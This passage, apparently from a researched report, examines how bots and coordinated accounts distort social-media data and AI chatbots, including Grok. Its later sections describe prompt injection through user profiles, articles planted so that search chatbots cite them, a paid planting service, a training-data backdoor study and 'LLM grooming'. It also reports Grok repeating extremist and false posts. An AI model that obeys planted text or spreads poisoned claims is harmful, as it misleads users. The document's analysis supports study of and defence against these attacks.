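| Health research, 2014–2019 | Posted about e-cigarettes and vaccines | A different mix of topics | Some, probably |
| Twitter's recommendations, 2023 | Blocked and reported chosen accounts together | Lower reputation scores, reportedly | Not necessarily |
| Debate on AI data centres, 2026 | Posted links and cartoons | No change shown | They won no audience |

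### Google's search results in 2010

In December 2009, Google began placing very recent tweets near the top of its search results. In *From Obscurity to Prominence in Minutes*, Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2010) used the Massachusetts special election for US Senate, held a month later, to argue that the new feature put lies and fabricated content on the first page of results, where they would not otherwise have appeared.

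Mustafaraj and Metaxas (2017) later explained the method more fully in *The Fake News Spreading Plague*. They say Google chose recent tweets, so people who wanted to attack a candidate posted the same message repeatedly to keep a fresh copy available. This would have annoyed their own followers, but they were trying to reach people who searched for the candidate. A screenshot from 12 January 2010 shows tweets attacking Coakley in Google's results for her name.

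The screenshot is good evidence that the output changed, but it doesn't show whether bots were responsible. Mustafaraj and Metaxas say that the accounts repeating messages could be real users or bots. The best-known bots of that election can't have written the tweets in the screenshot, because those bots were created three days later.

Those bots were nine accounts with names such as "CoakleyAgainstU", all opened within 15 minutes on 15 January. In 138 minutes they sent 929 tweets to 573 people. Every tweet linked to a website that took a speech out of context to claim falsely that Coakley opposed employing Catholics in emergency rooms. New accounts have no followers, so the bots addressed their tweets to people who were already discussing the election, and 143 of those people retweeted the message. The researchers estimated an audience of 61,732 based on the followers of those who retweeted,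 although many of those followers probably never saw the message.

People who retweeted the claim did not always believe it. The journalist John Carney passed it on with the comment "Wow! Political Tweetbots!" and removed the link. A service that counted retweets would have treated him as a supporter of the message.

Twitter suspended all nine accounts, but that did not remove everything they had started. Mustafaraj and Metaxas tested Google's feature and found that it left out tweets from accounts that looked like spammers but still showed other people's retweets of them, so the false claim could have reached Google through real users. Google later dropped the feature for some years. When it brought tweets back, a search for a politician showed the politician's own tweets instead of strangers' tweets about them.

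The nine accounts were automated and got an unusually strong response, but they were not strictly socialbots. Their purpose was clear from their names, and each sent about 100 nearly identical tweets in just over two hours.

The bот tweets' effect on a count would have depended on the period it covered. Mustafaraj, Finn and colleagues, in *Vocal Minority versus Silent Majority*, collected 234,697 tweets about the two candidates from 13 to 20 January. The 929 bot tweets would be 0.4% of that total, too few to matter to a forecast based on the whole week. But at the week's average rate, only about 2,800 tweets would have appeared during the 138 minutes of bot activity, so the bots could have raised the mentions on a live chart by about a third.

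Real enthusiasts distorted the data far more. The 574 most active accounts wrote 29.5% of the tweets, over twice as many as the 32,817 accounts that tweeted once. One user sent 115 tweets urging people to join Brown's Facebook page and 54 urging them to follow him on Twitter. Within a week, Brown's Facebook fans quadrupled and his Twitter followers doubled, though many lived in other states and could not vote in the election. A social media analyst then used these numbers to predict that Brown would "trounce" Coakley, and 765 tweets mentioned "polls" of this kind. Brown's supporters had probably changed a real forecast without any bots. The analyst picked the right winner, but Brown won by only about five points.

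Nobody knows whether the nine accounts won Brown any votes. Science News (2012) called it impossible to say.

On a staff page at Wellesley College, Metaxas concludes more broadly that online social media data alone cannot predict elections. He argues that if such forecasts worked, propagandists would manipulate the data to make their own side appear to be winning, and the forecasts would stop working. This argument is strongest for a well-known forecast with a published method. It also assumes that the manipulation would go unnoticed, but Twitter did notice the nine accounts. *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (2012) discusses them under the heading of removing noise from data. A forecaster could remove nine bots fairly easily but would have more trouble justifying the removal of 574 real people.

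### False trends in Turkey

Twitter's trends list was itself a data-gathering service that turned users' posts into a new ranking every five minutes. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2021) found that a flaw in how Twitter calculated this ranking had allowed a trade in false trends to develop in Turkey. Astroturfing is coordinated false activity that makes a cause or topic look popular. This kind was "ephemeral" because the accounts deleted their posts almost immediately.

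In a typical attack, hundreds of accounts each posted one tweet within a few minutes, all containing the phrase that a customer wanted to promote. They deleted the tweets, usually within ten minutes. Twitter still counted the deleted tweets when it ranked trends, so the phrase rose up the list. In 71% of the cases that the researchers could time precisely, all the attack tweets they could see had been deleted before the phrase became a trend.

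To observe an attack from the inside, the researchers opened an account and signed it up for a scheme that offered free followers and stole users' passwords. Over the next six months, the scheme's operators posted 563 tweets from the account.

These tweets were nonsense, apparently made of words that a program had picked at random from a Turkish dictionary, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". This made the attacks easy to recognise in an archive of the 1% sample stream, which also recorded deletions. The researchers called a trend false if the archive contained at least four such tweets, which implies about 400 on all of Twitter, and if the accounts had deleted more than 45% of them. They tested this rule on 851 trends that they had classified by hand. It found 98.9% of the false ones and flagged none of the others.

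Between June 2015 and September 2019, the researchers found more than 19,000 false trends and 108,000 accounts that had promoted them. For the last eleven weeks of that period they had also recorded the trends list every five minutes, so they could calculate what share of each day's top trends was false:

| Trends list | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 47.5% | 26.7% |
| World | 13.7% | 19.7% |

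The highest daily share of false trends in Turkey's top five was 68.4%, four days before Istanbul repeated its election for mayor on 23 June 2019. These eleven weeks were not typical of later years. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) put the share in the top five at 21% for 2020 and 30% for most of 2021. All these figures are probably too low, because the 1% sample misses some attacks. They also count each trend once, however long it lasted. False trends typically stayed on the list for 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other top-ten trends, so someone checking the list at a random moment would probably have seen an even larger share of false ones.

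Bots also gather around phrases that are already popular, so the researchers had to show that the attacks came first. In 90.6% of the false trends they timed, deleted tweets made up at least half of the tweets posted about the phrase before it reached the list. The researchers describe these trends as created "from scratch", which is a little strong if real users wrote up to half of the tweets. But false trends reached the list about five minutes after the typical tweet about them, compared with 63 minutes for other trends, which supports the researchers' description.

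This is stronger evidence of damage than the other cases provide, because most of these phrases would have had little chance of trending without the attack. Even small attacks could work. In a single minute in February 2023, 200 accounts posted a phrase accusing Elon Musk of ruining Twitter. It reached first place in Turkey's trends and eighth worldwide.

The accounts didn't need to pass for people while attacking, because nobody was supposed to read the tweets, but many of them belonged to real people. Elmas and Overdorf's team examined 1,031 accounts that were still active and found 486 that held normal conversations and wrote original tweets. The team suspected that most of these had been hijacked. Some had posted slogans for the Turkish opposition and then praised President Erdoğan in tweets they quickly deleted. The researchers interviewed 13 owners and confirmed that somebody else was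 partly controlling their accounts. Some owners hadn't known, while others knew but felt helpless or didn't think the problem was big enough to deal with.

The operators seem to have worked for anyone who paid. One group of accounts promoted 80 slogans for the main opposition party and 80 for the governing party. About a third of the 6,566 false trends in 2019 were illicit advertisements, mostly for betting sites. Another 1,219 were appeals to the government, for example to hire food engineers or pardon prisoners. ÇiftlikBank, a fraudulent investment scheme that posed as a farming company, appeared in 29 false trends before its head fled with $129 million. Nobody has shown how much of that money the trends brought in.

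Twitter may have recognised some of the activity as false. Besides the ranking, it published an estimate of how many tweets each trend had received. In the 1% sample, false trends had more surviving tweets than other trends, but Twitter's estimates for them were lower. The researchers suggest that Twitter excluded suspicious accounts from this estimate. If so, it still let those accounts influence the ranking.

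They reported the flaw to Twitter in July 2019 and again in June 2020. Twitter acknowledged the attacks, but they continued. By the end of 2022, Elmas had identified 212,000 accounts and 29,000 false trends. At least six times, Twitter had removed or disabled thousands of the accounts at once, and each time the operators replaced them, often with accounts already more than a year old. In April 2023, a month before Turkey's general election, false trends still made up between 9% and 35% of the daily top five.

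### How deletion misled researchers

Anyone who searched Twitter after noticing a false trend would have found almost none of the tweets that caused it. Most of the remaining tweets came from people who had seen the phrase on the trends list and reacted to it.

An attack pushed the hashtag #SuriyelilerDefolsun ("Syrians, get out") onto Turkey's trends list on 3 September 2018. The hashtag caused a public controversy, and newspapers and academics discussed it as if the public had started it. One thesis said that social media users had launched it because they feared a new wave of migration. Elmas later counted at least five studies that had made this mistake.

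The data in those studies may have contained no bot posts. Even a perfect bot detector would not have helped, because the bots' tweets were gone before the researchers began collecting. Live collection by keyword would also have failed unless the researchers had guessed the hashtag before it became a trend.

The error affects some of their conclusions more than others. A study of the language people used about Syrians may still be sound, since real people wrote the surviving tweets. A study that treated the size of the reaction as spontaneous would be wrong, because Twitter had first told millions of users that the slogan was popular. No one can say how many people would have used the hashtag otherwise. The attack doesn't prove that the hostility was false, though some people used the hashtag to object to the slogan.

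False trends could also affect data from other sites. On Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish site where users comment on topics of the day, people wrote 265 entries about #SuriyelilerDefolsun and 352 about #ÇünküÇaldılar ("Because they stole"), a false trend that accused the opposition in Istanbul of stealing votes. A service that collected only from Ekşi Sözlük would have recorded genuine interest in both slogans. But many false trends had no such effect. When an attack promoted a café in the city of Samsun, only the attackers' accounts tweeted about it.

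Live services, by contrast, could collect the nonsense tweets before they were deleted. Elmas found 1.04 million of these tweets in the 1% sample, which suggests roughly 100 million on all of Twitter between 2015 and 2022. The random words in them could match a service's keywords by accident. For example, a system that tracked the Turkish word for "frost" to monitor the weather might have collected the tweet about the milk panel.

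Maps that use tweet locations were at particular risk because the accounts attached false locations to many tweets, perhaps to make a trend look nationwide. In the Turkish data, tweets about false trends made up 25% of all tweets but 78% of those with a location. Among accounts that gave at least two locations, the average account appeared to travel 24,582 km in a week. Elmas and Overdorf's team did not test whether any real map had included these tweets, so damage to maps is plausible but undocumented.

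The researchers could detect this because the free 1% stream recorded deletions. Now that X offers the sample only through its Enterprise sales team, a similar attack would be harder for outsiders to discover.

### False signals in the stock market

On Twitter, a cashtag is a dollar sign followed by a company's stock-market symbol, such as $AAPL for Apple. Cresci, Lillo and colleagues (2018), in *$FAKE*, examined 9 million tweets about companies on five US markets. They found groups of accounts that mentioned obscure, low-value stocks in the same tweets as popular ones, a practice they called "cashtag piggybacking". Someone who searched for Apple would come across the obscure company, and a program that counted cashtags would register a sudden rise in interest in it.

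A bot detector classified 71% of the accounts that posted these suspicious tweets as bots. Such labels can be wrong, but Twitter suspended 37% of the accounts within a few months, which gives the labels some support. The accounts were closer to spammers than to socialbots, since their strings of stock symbols did little to imitate conversation. The study is good evidence that bots contaminated the data, but it did not establish that the tweets had moved a share price or spoiled a forecast.

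On 23 April 2013, hackers moved share prices with a false tweet, without needing a bot. They took over the account of the Associated Press news agency and announced that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones share index fell by about 1% within minutes, then recovered once people learned that the report was false. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a survey of research, quotes users who were already asking "Is this real or hacked?"

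The hackers needed only one tweet because readers trusted the Associated Press, whereas the stock bots had no such trust to exploit and needed many. Limiting each account to one post would have restrained the bots but would not have stopped the false news report. Automated systems may have contributed to the fall, since some trading firms used software to read the news, but human traders could also see the tweet.

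The hack came eight days after the Boston Marathon bombing, which had already shown how unreliable popular tweets could be in a crisis. The survey cites Gupta and colleagues, who found that 29% of the most viral content about the bombing was rumour or fabrication and 51% was opinion or general comment, while only the remaining 20% was true information. An emergency service that selected the most widely shared tweets would have received more false reports than true ones. Malicious accounts had posted some of the false reports, but the percentages don't show how many came from bots, liars or people who were mistaken.

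### Public health: what people post and what people see

Health researchers use Twitter to learn how people talk about habits and treatments they might not mention in a survey. In *E-Cigarette Surveillance With Social Media Data* (2017), Allem, Ferrara and colleagues collected about 6 million tweets about e-cigarettes and used software to separate likely bots from people. The bots were more likely to use hashtags about quitting smoking and about new products, while people wrote more about vaping as a habit and an identity.

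A difference like this can distort percentages. Suppose, hypothetically, that bots wrote 10% of the tweets, and that half of their tweets mentioned quitting smoking, compared with a tenth of people's. A researcher who did not remove the bots would report that 14% of tweets mentioned quitting instead of 10%, and might overestimate how popular e-cigarettes were as a treatment. The direction of this error follows from the study's findings.

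In *Weaponized Health Communication* (2018), Broniatowski, Jamison and colleagues studied tweets about vaccines from 2014 to 2017. They found that several kinds of bots and Russian "trolls" (fake accounts run by people) tweeted about vaccination more often than average users. Accounts known for spreading spam and malicious software posted more anti-vaccine content, while the Russian accounts promoted both sides.

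Accounts that argue both sides equally cancel each other out only if the public is also evenly divided. Suppose 10% of real tweets about vaccines oppose them, and trolls post 5% of all tweets on the subject, half for and half against. The share against vaccines would rise from 10% to 12%, a fifth higher than the real figure, and vaccines would seem more controversial than they were.

Dunn, Surian and colleagues (2020) found much less reason for concern in *Limited Role of Bots in Spreading Vaccine-Critical Information Among Active Twitter Users in the United States*. They sampled 53,188 American users and worked out which of 21 million vaccine tweets each could have seen from the accounts they followed. Over nearly three years, the median user could have seen 757 such tweets, of which 27 were critical of vaccines and none came from a bot. Only 2.1% of the users had retweeted a bot's tweet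 about vaccines.

The results are compatible because Broniatowski's team studied how often suspicious accounts posted, whereas Dunn's team studied how much of that material could have reached ordinary users. Dunn's results make it unlikely that bots had changed many Americans' minds about vaccines. They are much less relevant to a service that collects every tweet containing the word "vaccine", even those from accounts with no followers. None of the three studies showed that a health agency had published a wrong figure or made a bad decision because of bots.

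### Recommendations and search

Bots can also affect a system without posting anything. Twitter published much of the code behind its recommendations at the end of March 2023. Within days, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities had a new entry, CVE-2023-29218. According to the entry, a group of accounts could lower another account's reputation score by unfollowing, muting, blocking and reporting it together. Twitter would then show that account's posts to fewer people.

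The entry says that attackers exploited this weakness in March and April 2023, but it does not report how much any account's audience shrank. The attackers may not have been socialbots, since real people who disliked someone could have organised the same campaign. Twitter would have had trouble telling such a campaign from a sincere reaction to an abusive account. An outside service that collected posts could not detect the blocks and mutes used in the attack, because they are not public. It might record only that the target was getting fewer replies and reposts, and give that account less weight.

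In January 2026, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, wrote that the Chinese government floods X's search results with pornography during political unrest (Zhang, 2026, *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*). He said the government had 5 to 10 million accounts, registered before X tightened its sign-up rules. During China's protests against Covid lockdowns in November 2022, people who searched for the names of large Chinese cities found pornography, gambling posts and escort advertisements.

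The claim about the government's role comes from Bier, but users could see the change in the search results. These accounts behaved like spammers and did not pose as protesters or residents. They would greatly inflate a count of posts about Shanghai, although a service could filter out pornography much more easily than invented reports of a protest.

### Posts that nobody reads

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 false accounts in what it called a bot farm. It described them as "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts" (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). The announcement drew attention because of 200 accounts that had posted about AI data centres in the United States in a way that X said "could manipulate a legitimate debate".

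The posts claimed that data centres were raising household electricity bills and straining the power grid. Some included AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) points out that electricity prices had risen near data centres and that many Americans already disliked them. A bot's post can therefore be accurate and still mislead a service that counts opinions, because the service treats the post as a real person's view.

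Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, searched a database that preserves material from suspended accounts for an unusual hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that X probably suspended them before they could gain a following. Linvill called the affair a "non-story" and said that "no real humans" had seen the posts.

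This contradicts the headline of TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, which says that the bots had posted to "thousands of followers". Linvill's evidence is more direct, but it covers only 59 of the 200 accounts, or about 30%. Those 59 came from a search for a single hashtag, so the others may have drawn more engagement. A lack of engagement also doesn't prove that nobody saw a post, since most people who read one don't like, repost or answer it. Even so, the bots almost certainly reached fewer people than X's announcement about them, which had 3.2 million views by 1 September.

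Those 59 accounts failed to infiltrate, but they could still have affected a count of posts, because a keyword filter includes posts whether or not anyone has read them. Many of their posts were about a subject that few people discuss on X, an auction in which power companies sell future generating capacity to the operator of a regional grid. If a service had found, say, 300 real posts about the auction that week and had collected the 90 bot posts before X suspended the accounts, the bot posts would have made up 23% of its data. In a count of all posts about data centres, 90 more would hardly have mattered. A service that weighted posts by their likes would have given them no weight, and one that searched X after the suspensions would not have found them.

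X has not said what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. If each of the 200,000 had posted once about the same subject, they would have produced nearly as many posts as the Massachusetts election drew in a week, even if none of them had any followers.

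## What changes when an AI model reads the posts?

Someone who wants to know what X users think of a mayor can now ask a chatbot. Chatbots run on language models, programs that learn to continue a piece of writing by processing huge collections of text. Posts can reach a model in two ways. A developer can include them in the text the model learns from, long before anyone asks about the mayor. Or the chatbot can search for posts when someone asks, and the model writes an answer from the results.

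X's chatbot, Grok, can search public posts and the web when it answers a question, according to X's help page. X may also share public posts, profiles and engagement figures with xAI, which develops Grok, to train its models. Fortune (2023) quoted Elon Musk calling the live access to posts "a massive advantage over other models". Mei, Wolfe and colleagues report in *Grok in the Wild* that millions of people use Grok on X each week.

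### Why selection matters more than the total

In the earlier example of the mayor, bots wrote one-sixth of the posts that a service counted. A chatbot might read only 20 of those posts. If its search picked them at random, three or four would come from bots. If it picked the posts with the most likes, all 20 could come from bots if the bots had all liked one another's posts, but none would if nobody had liked the bots' posts.

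A narrow question makes selection even more important. Suppose one bot posts that police arrested the mayor last night. That post would barely change a count of 10,000 posts. But if someone asks a chatbot whether police arrested the mayor, it may be the only post that matches the question.

A model also has an advantage over a count of posts, because it can compare a post with news reports and flag the post if it finds no confirmation. Testing would show whether a particular chatbot does this.

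Infiltration helps a bot if the search favours popular posts. xAI's privacy policy, in a copy kept by ConductAtlas, states that the service uses follower counts, views, likes and reposts as well as the posts. The clause doesn't specify whether likes make a post more likely to appear in an answer.

Readers often can't check the selection either. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok to verify. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches. Grok gave 30,390 answers about these posts, but only 968 of the posts displayed a Community Note, a correction written by X's users.

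### Jokes that became headlines

In early April 2024, X began testing news summaries written by Grok in place of the trends list for paying users. Grok wrote a headline and a paragraph based on the latest posts on a subject, according to Gizmodo's *The Most Embarrassing Blunders From Elon Musk's Attempt at AI-Generated News*. By mid-April, it had produced several false stories.

The most serious case came on 4 April, when X promoted the headline "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles", as Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024) reported. No such attack had taken place. France 24's *Musk's X publishes fake news headline on Iran-Israel* (2024) traced the story to verified users who had started spamming it. A verified account can still be automated, but nobody seems to have shown that these were.

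Jokes about the solar eclipse on 8 April caused the next error. Grok generated the headline "Sun's Odd Behavior: Experts Baffled", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Grok Creates Bizarre Fake News About the Solar Eclipse*. About a week later, the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in a game, and fans posted that he was "throwing bricks", slang for missing badly. Grok generated a story that he had been vandalising homes in Sacramento. The story also included made-up details about broken windows and a police investigation, and it reached fifth place on the trending list, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024).

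Know Your Meme (2024), a site that documents internet jokes, traces the Thompson story to a text that users were copying and pasting. An AI model can mistake many copies of one joke for many independent reports, and Sakaki's earthquake detector has the same weakness. But the people posting this joke were fans having fun, so removing every bot would not have prevented the mistake.

Reports differ on how X chose the posts behind these summaries. Gizmodo describes them as the latest posts, while Columbia Journalism Review describes a later version of the feature as based on popular ones. The difference matters to an attacker because a new bot can always write the latest post, but it needs an audience or help from other bots to make one popular.

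### Grok's errors since 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI apologised and blamed old code that had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes more of the apology, which says the code was active for 16 hours and was independent of the language model. If that is right, the posts influenced Grok while it was writing its answers, not through training.

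Musk, quoted by PolitiFact, instead emphasized that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. Both explanations could be true, since a prompt on X is usually also a post, but bots are not the cause in either one.

Grok's answers are also public posts, so they can contaminate the material it later searches. Later that month, xAI had to stop it from giving its surname as Hitler. Willison, a software developer, found the correction in Grok's published instructions, which now included a warning that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" about Grok's own identity. The instruction covers false claims about Grok but not about other people, such as the mayor.

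Fetched text can also come from outside X. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, Grok wrongly identified the man who had tackled a gunman as "Edward Crabtree" instead of Ahmed. Information Age traced the false name to a news site registered on the day of the attack and apparently filled with AI-written articles. DW also found the name in numerous social media posts. It isn't clear whether people or bots wrote the posts, or whether Grok relied on them or on the site.

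In August 2026, Grok falsely accused Musk of a crime and produced a call to assassinate him. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok attributed this to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), citing Futurism, reports that users had put the claims in their own profiles and deliberately got Grok to repeat them. The users didn't need to be bots or have any followers to do this, but a socialbot's operator could have exploited the same weakness, since the operator also controls the bot's profile.

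Grok doesn't always repeat the most widely seen claim. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a Russian influence operation spread false allegations against Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio. Unger (2026), in *Even Grok Admits That X Is Promoting Lies*, asked Grok about the allegations, and it correctly answered that they were fabricated. Grok also told him that four accounts spreading them had drawn over 3 million views, against about 5,000 for two that debunked them. If those figures are right, the false version got about 600 times as many views. However, Unger asked after the watchdog NewsGuard had exposed the operation, so Grok could find a correction, and someone who asked earlier might have got a worse answer.

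### Can strangers plant a claim in an answer?

The incidents show that posts can spoil an answer, but not how easily an outsider can do it on purpose. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten chatbots that search the web, including Grok and ChatGPT. In April 2026 they published 27 articles on nine websites that the chatbots often cited. The articles covered an invented concept, an invented product and a matter of opinion that was already widely discussed. Each contained distinctive phrases or numbers so that the researchers could recognise its content in an answer.

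Eight of the ten chatbots cited an article about the invented concept within a week. The table gives the results from the day that each chatbot first cited an article on the topic:

| Topic | Answers citing a planted article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Existing matter of opinion | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages exclude chatbots that never cited a planted article on the topic, and the days before the other chatbots first cited one. Across all topics and all seven days, only 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. Grok was among the easiest to influence on the invented concept. It cited the articles in 30 of 32 answers and repeated their details in 17, but it never cited the planted articles on the other two topics.

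One likely reason is that a planted article on a familiar subject competes with thousands of others, while one on a subject nobody else has written about is the only thing to find. The topics also differed in other ways, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference is due to competition.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the choice of website mattered more than the number of articles. For each of five little-known places, they put one article on a site the chatbots often cited and a similar one on a site the chatbots rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site had a visible effect first every time. On the rarely cited sites, the most successful case took 20 articles to have an effect. In another case, 40 articles on a self-hosted blog had no effect within a week.

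Repetition on a favoured site increased citations, but with diminishing returns. Twenty articles received about five times as many citations as one, although each number of articles was tested with a different invented topic. A system that counts posts would give twenty posts twenty times the weight of one.

The researchers deleted all the articles on the eleventh day, but the Chinese chatbot Doubao kept citing them until the experiment ended four days later. A platform may therefore suspend a bot too late to keep the bot's claim out of a chatbot's answers.

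This is the best available measurement of the fetched route, but it didn't involve socialbots or X. The researchers opened their accounts by hand and wrote structured articles with headings and statistics rather than short posts. Reddit, the site that Grok cited most, was one of the harder places for a new account to publish. No one seems to have published an experiment that planted bot posts on X and measured the change in Grok's answers.

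Such planting is already for sale. Liu's team paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented research method. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites, using accounts that had promoted unrelated businesses before. Within another hour, Doubao had cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. The team made only one purchase, so the result is little evidence of how often such services succeed.

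Forecasting systems that use language models seem to have a similar weakness. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) reports that a single fake news article changed their forecasts. People make this mistake too. The paper cites a fake 2021 press release about a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

### Posts as training text

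Microsoft's Tay is the usual example of a chatbot corrupted by Twitter users, but it is weaker evidence about the risks of training on posts than people often assume. Microsoft released Tay in March 2016 and told users that it would learn from their conversations. Within a day, Tay was posting racist and pro-Nazi messages, and Microsoft withdrew it and blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst messages appeared because users had told Tay to repeat what they wrote, which a program can do without learning anything. As far as anyone knows, the attackers were also people rather than socialbots.

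Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities have since tested how much planted text it takes to give a model a "backdoor", a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They wanted the model to write gibberish when the trigger was present and behave normally otherwise. Their planted documents began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words).

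The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The larger models received more ordinary text, as is usual. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 planted documents and trained each version three times. One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 420,000 of about 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

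These results suggest that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. The difference is probably largely because the trigger doesn't appear in ordinary text, so adding more ordinary text gives the model no examples that contradict the planted ones. The study didn't test false claims, and a false claim about a well-known mayor would have to compete with everything else in the training text about that mayor.

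The result is also hard to apply to posts. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while half the posts in one large Twitter collection had fewer than about 30. It would take about 14,000 posts of that length to supply the same amount of text, and nobody knows whether text in such small pieces would work. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so they didn't test whether a developer's filters would have removed pages of gibberish. They also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

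### Training on popular posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, used real Twitter posts to test a different kind of damage. They built two sets of about 1.2 million tokens each from a million posts dated 2021 to 2023. The "junk" set contained posts with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The comparison set contained posts with more than 100 tokens and no engagement. They trained four existing models further on one set or the other, then retrained each model to follow instructions.

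The results for one of them, Llama 3 8B, were:

| Test | Without posts | Long, ignored posts | Short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions answered correctly | 77.2% | 72.1% | 57.2% |
| Score for using information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |

The model trained on popular posts often skipped reasoning steps before answering. Popular posts still did more damage on all three tests when the researchers chose posts by popularity alone, so length wasn't the only cause. Further instruction training helped, but even 50,000 examples left the science score 17.3 points below the original model's.

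The proportion of bad text mattered in this experiment, unlike in the backdoor study. The science score was 71.2% when junk made up a fifth of the posts, less than a point below the score with no junk, and 69.3% when junk made up half. A developer who mixes some posts into a much larger collection of books and web pages would probably see a much smaller effect than the one in the table.

The study doesn't separate bots from people, so it can't show whether bots made the posts more harmful. Most of the bots in the earlier infiltration tests would have struggled to get a post into the popular set, which required more than 500 responses. The experiment also measured the models' abilities, not their opinions, and a model that reasons badly about science isn't necessarily more likely to say that the mayor is corrupt.

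### Writing for future models

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) predict that attackers will use large "swarms" of AI-run accounts to influence what AI models learn in training. The accounts in a swarm keep consistent identities, work towards a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. They could fill the web with invented conversations, which developers would collect as training text, and the next generation of models would learn the claims in them. Schroeder and colleagues call this "LLM grooming".

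Some researchers argue that the threat is already real and point to the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin group of websites. It copies the same articles across hundreds of web addresses, its pages are awkward to use, and few people visit them. The researchers infer that its main audience is the software that gathers text for language models. These features are reasonable evidence of the operators' intentions, but they don't show that any model learned the claims. The network also consists of websites rather than socialbots.

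*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) says the harms it predicts depend on factors such as how platforms rank posts. It reports that, as of October 2026, there was still no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, although the technology they would need was advancing quickly.

Audits of whether chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims have produced very different results. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated them in about a third of their answers. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this finding later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% mentioned the network's sites. They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts and that some of its questions invited false answers.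 They concluded that chatbots mostly cited the network when reliable sources had written little on the subject, much as Liu's planted articles worked best on an invented concept.

A lack of reliable sources can't explain every error. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Some gave wrong answers even after Full Fact had published its corrections.

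Even an accurate audit may not reveal how a claim reached the chatbot. If an answer links to a Pravda article, the chatbot probably found the article by searching, so the link doesn't show that the model learned the claim in training. Auditors could investigate whether it did by repeating their questions with web search switched off. A model may also agree with a false claim only because the question assumes it is true, so auditors would need to ask about similar claims that nobody had planted.

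## Can a service detect bots or limit their effect?

A service can look for bots in its data and remove them, or calculate its results in a way that gives bots less influence. Most research concerns removal, and published detectors often score above 90%. But those scores come from tests on accounts that researchers had already sorted into bots and people, and they tend to fall on new kinds of bots.

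### How a detector learns

Most bot detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort items. In a 2014 study separate from the 120-bot experiment, Freitas and colleagues built one from a collection of nearly 55 million Twitter accounts and their tweets up to August 2009. Twitter had suspended 379,340 of those accounts by February 2011.

Suspension alone doesn't prove that an account is a bot, so the researchers added a timing test, which an account fails if it posts at suspiciously regular moments. They ran it on the suspended accounts and on a million others:

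| | Failed the test | Passed | Too few tweets to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended | 19,115 | 25,355 | 334,869 |
| Not suspended | 5,755 | 91,118 | 903,127 |

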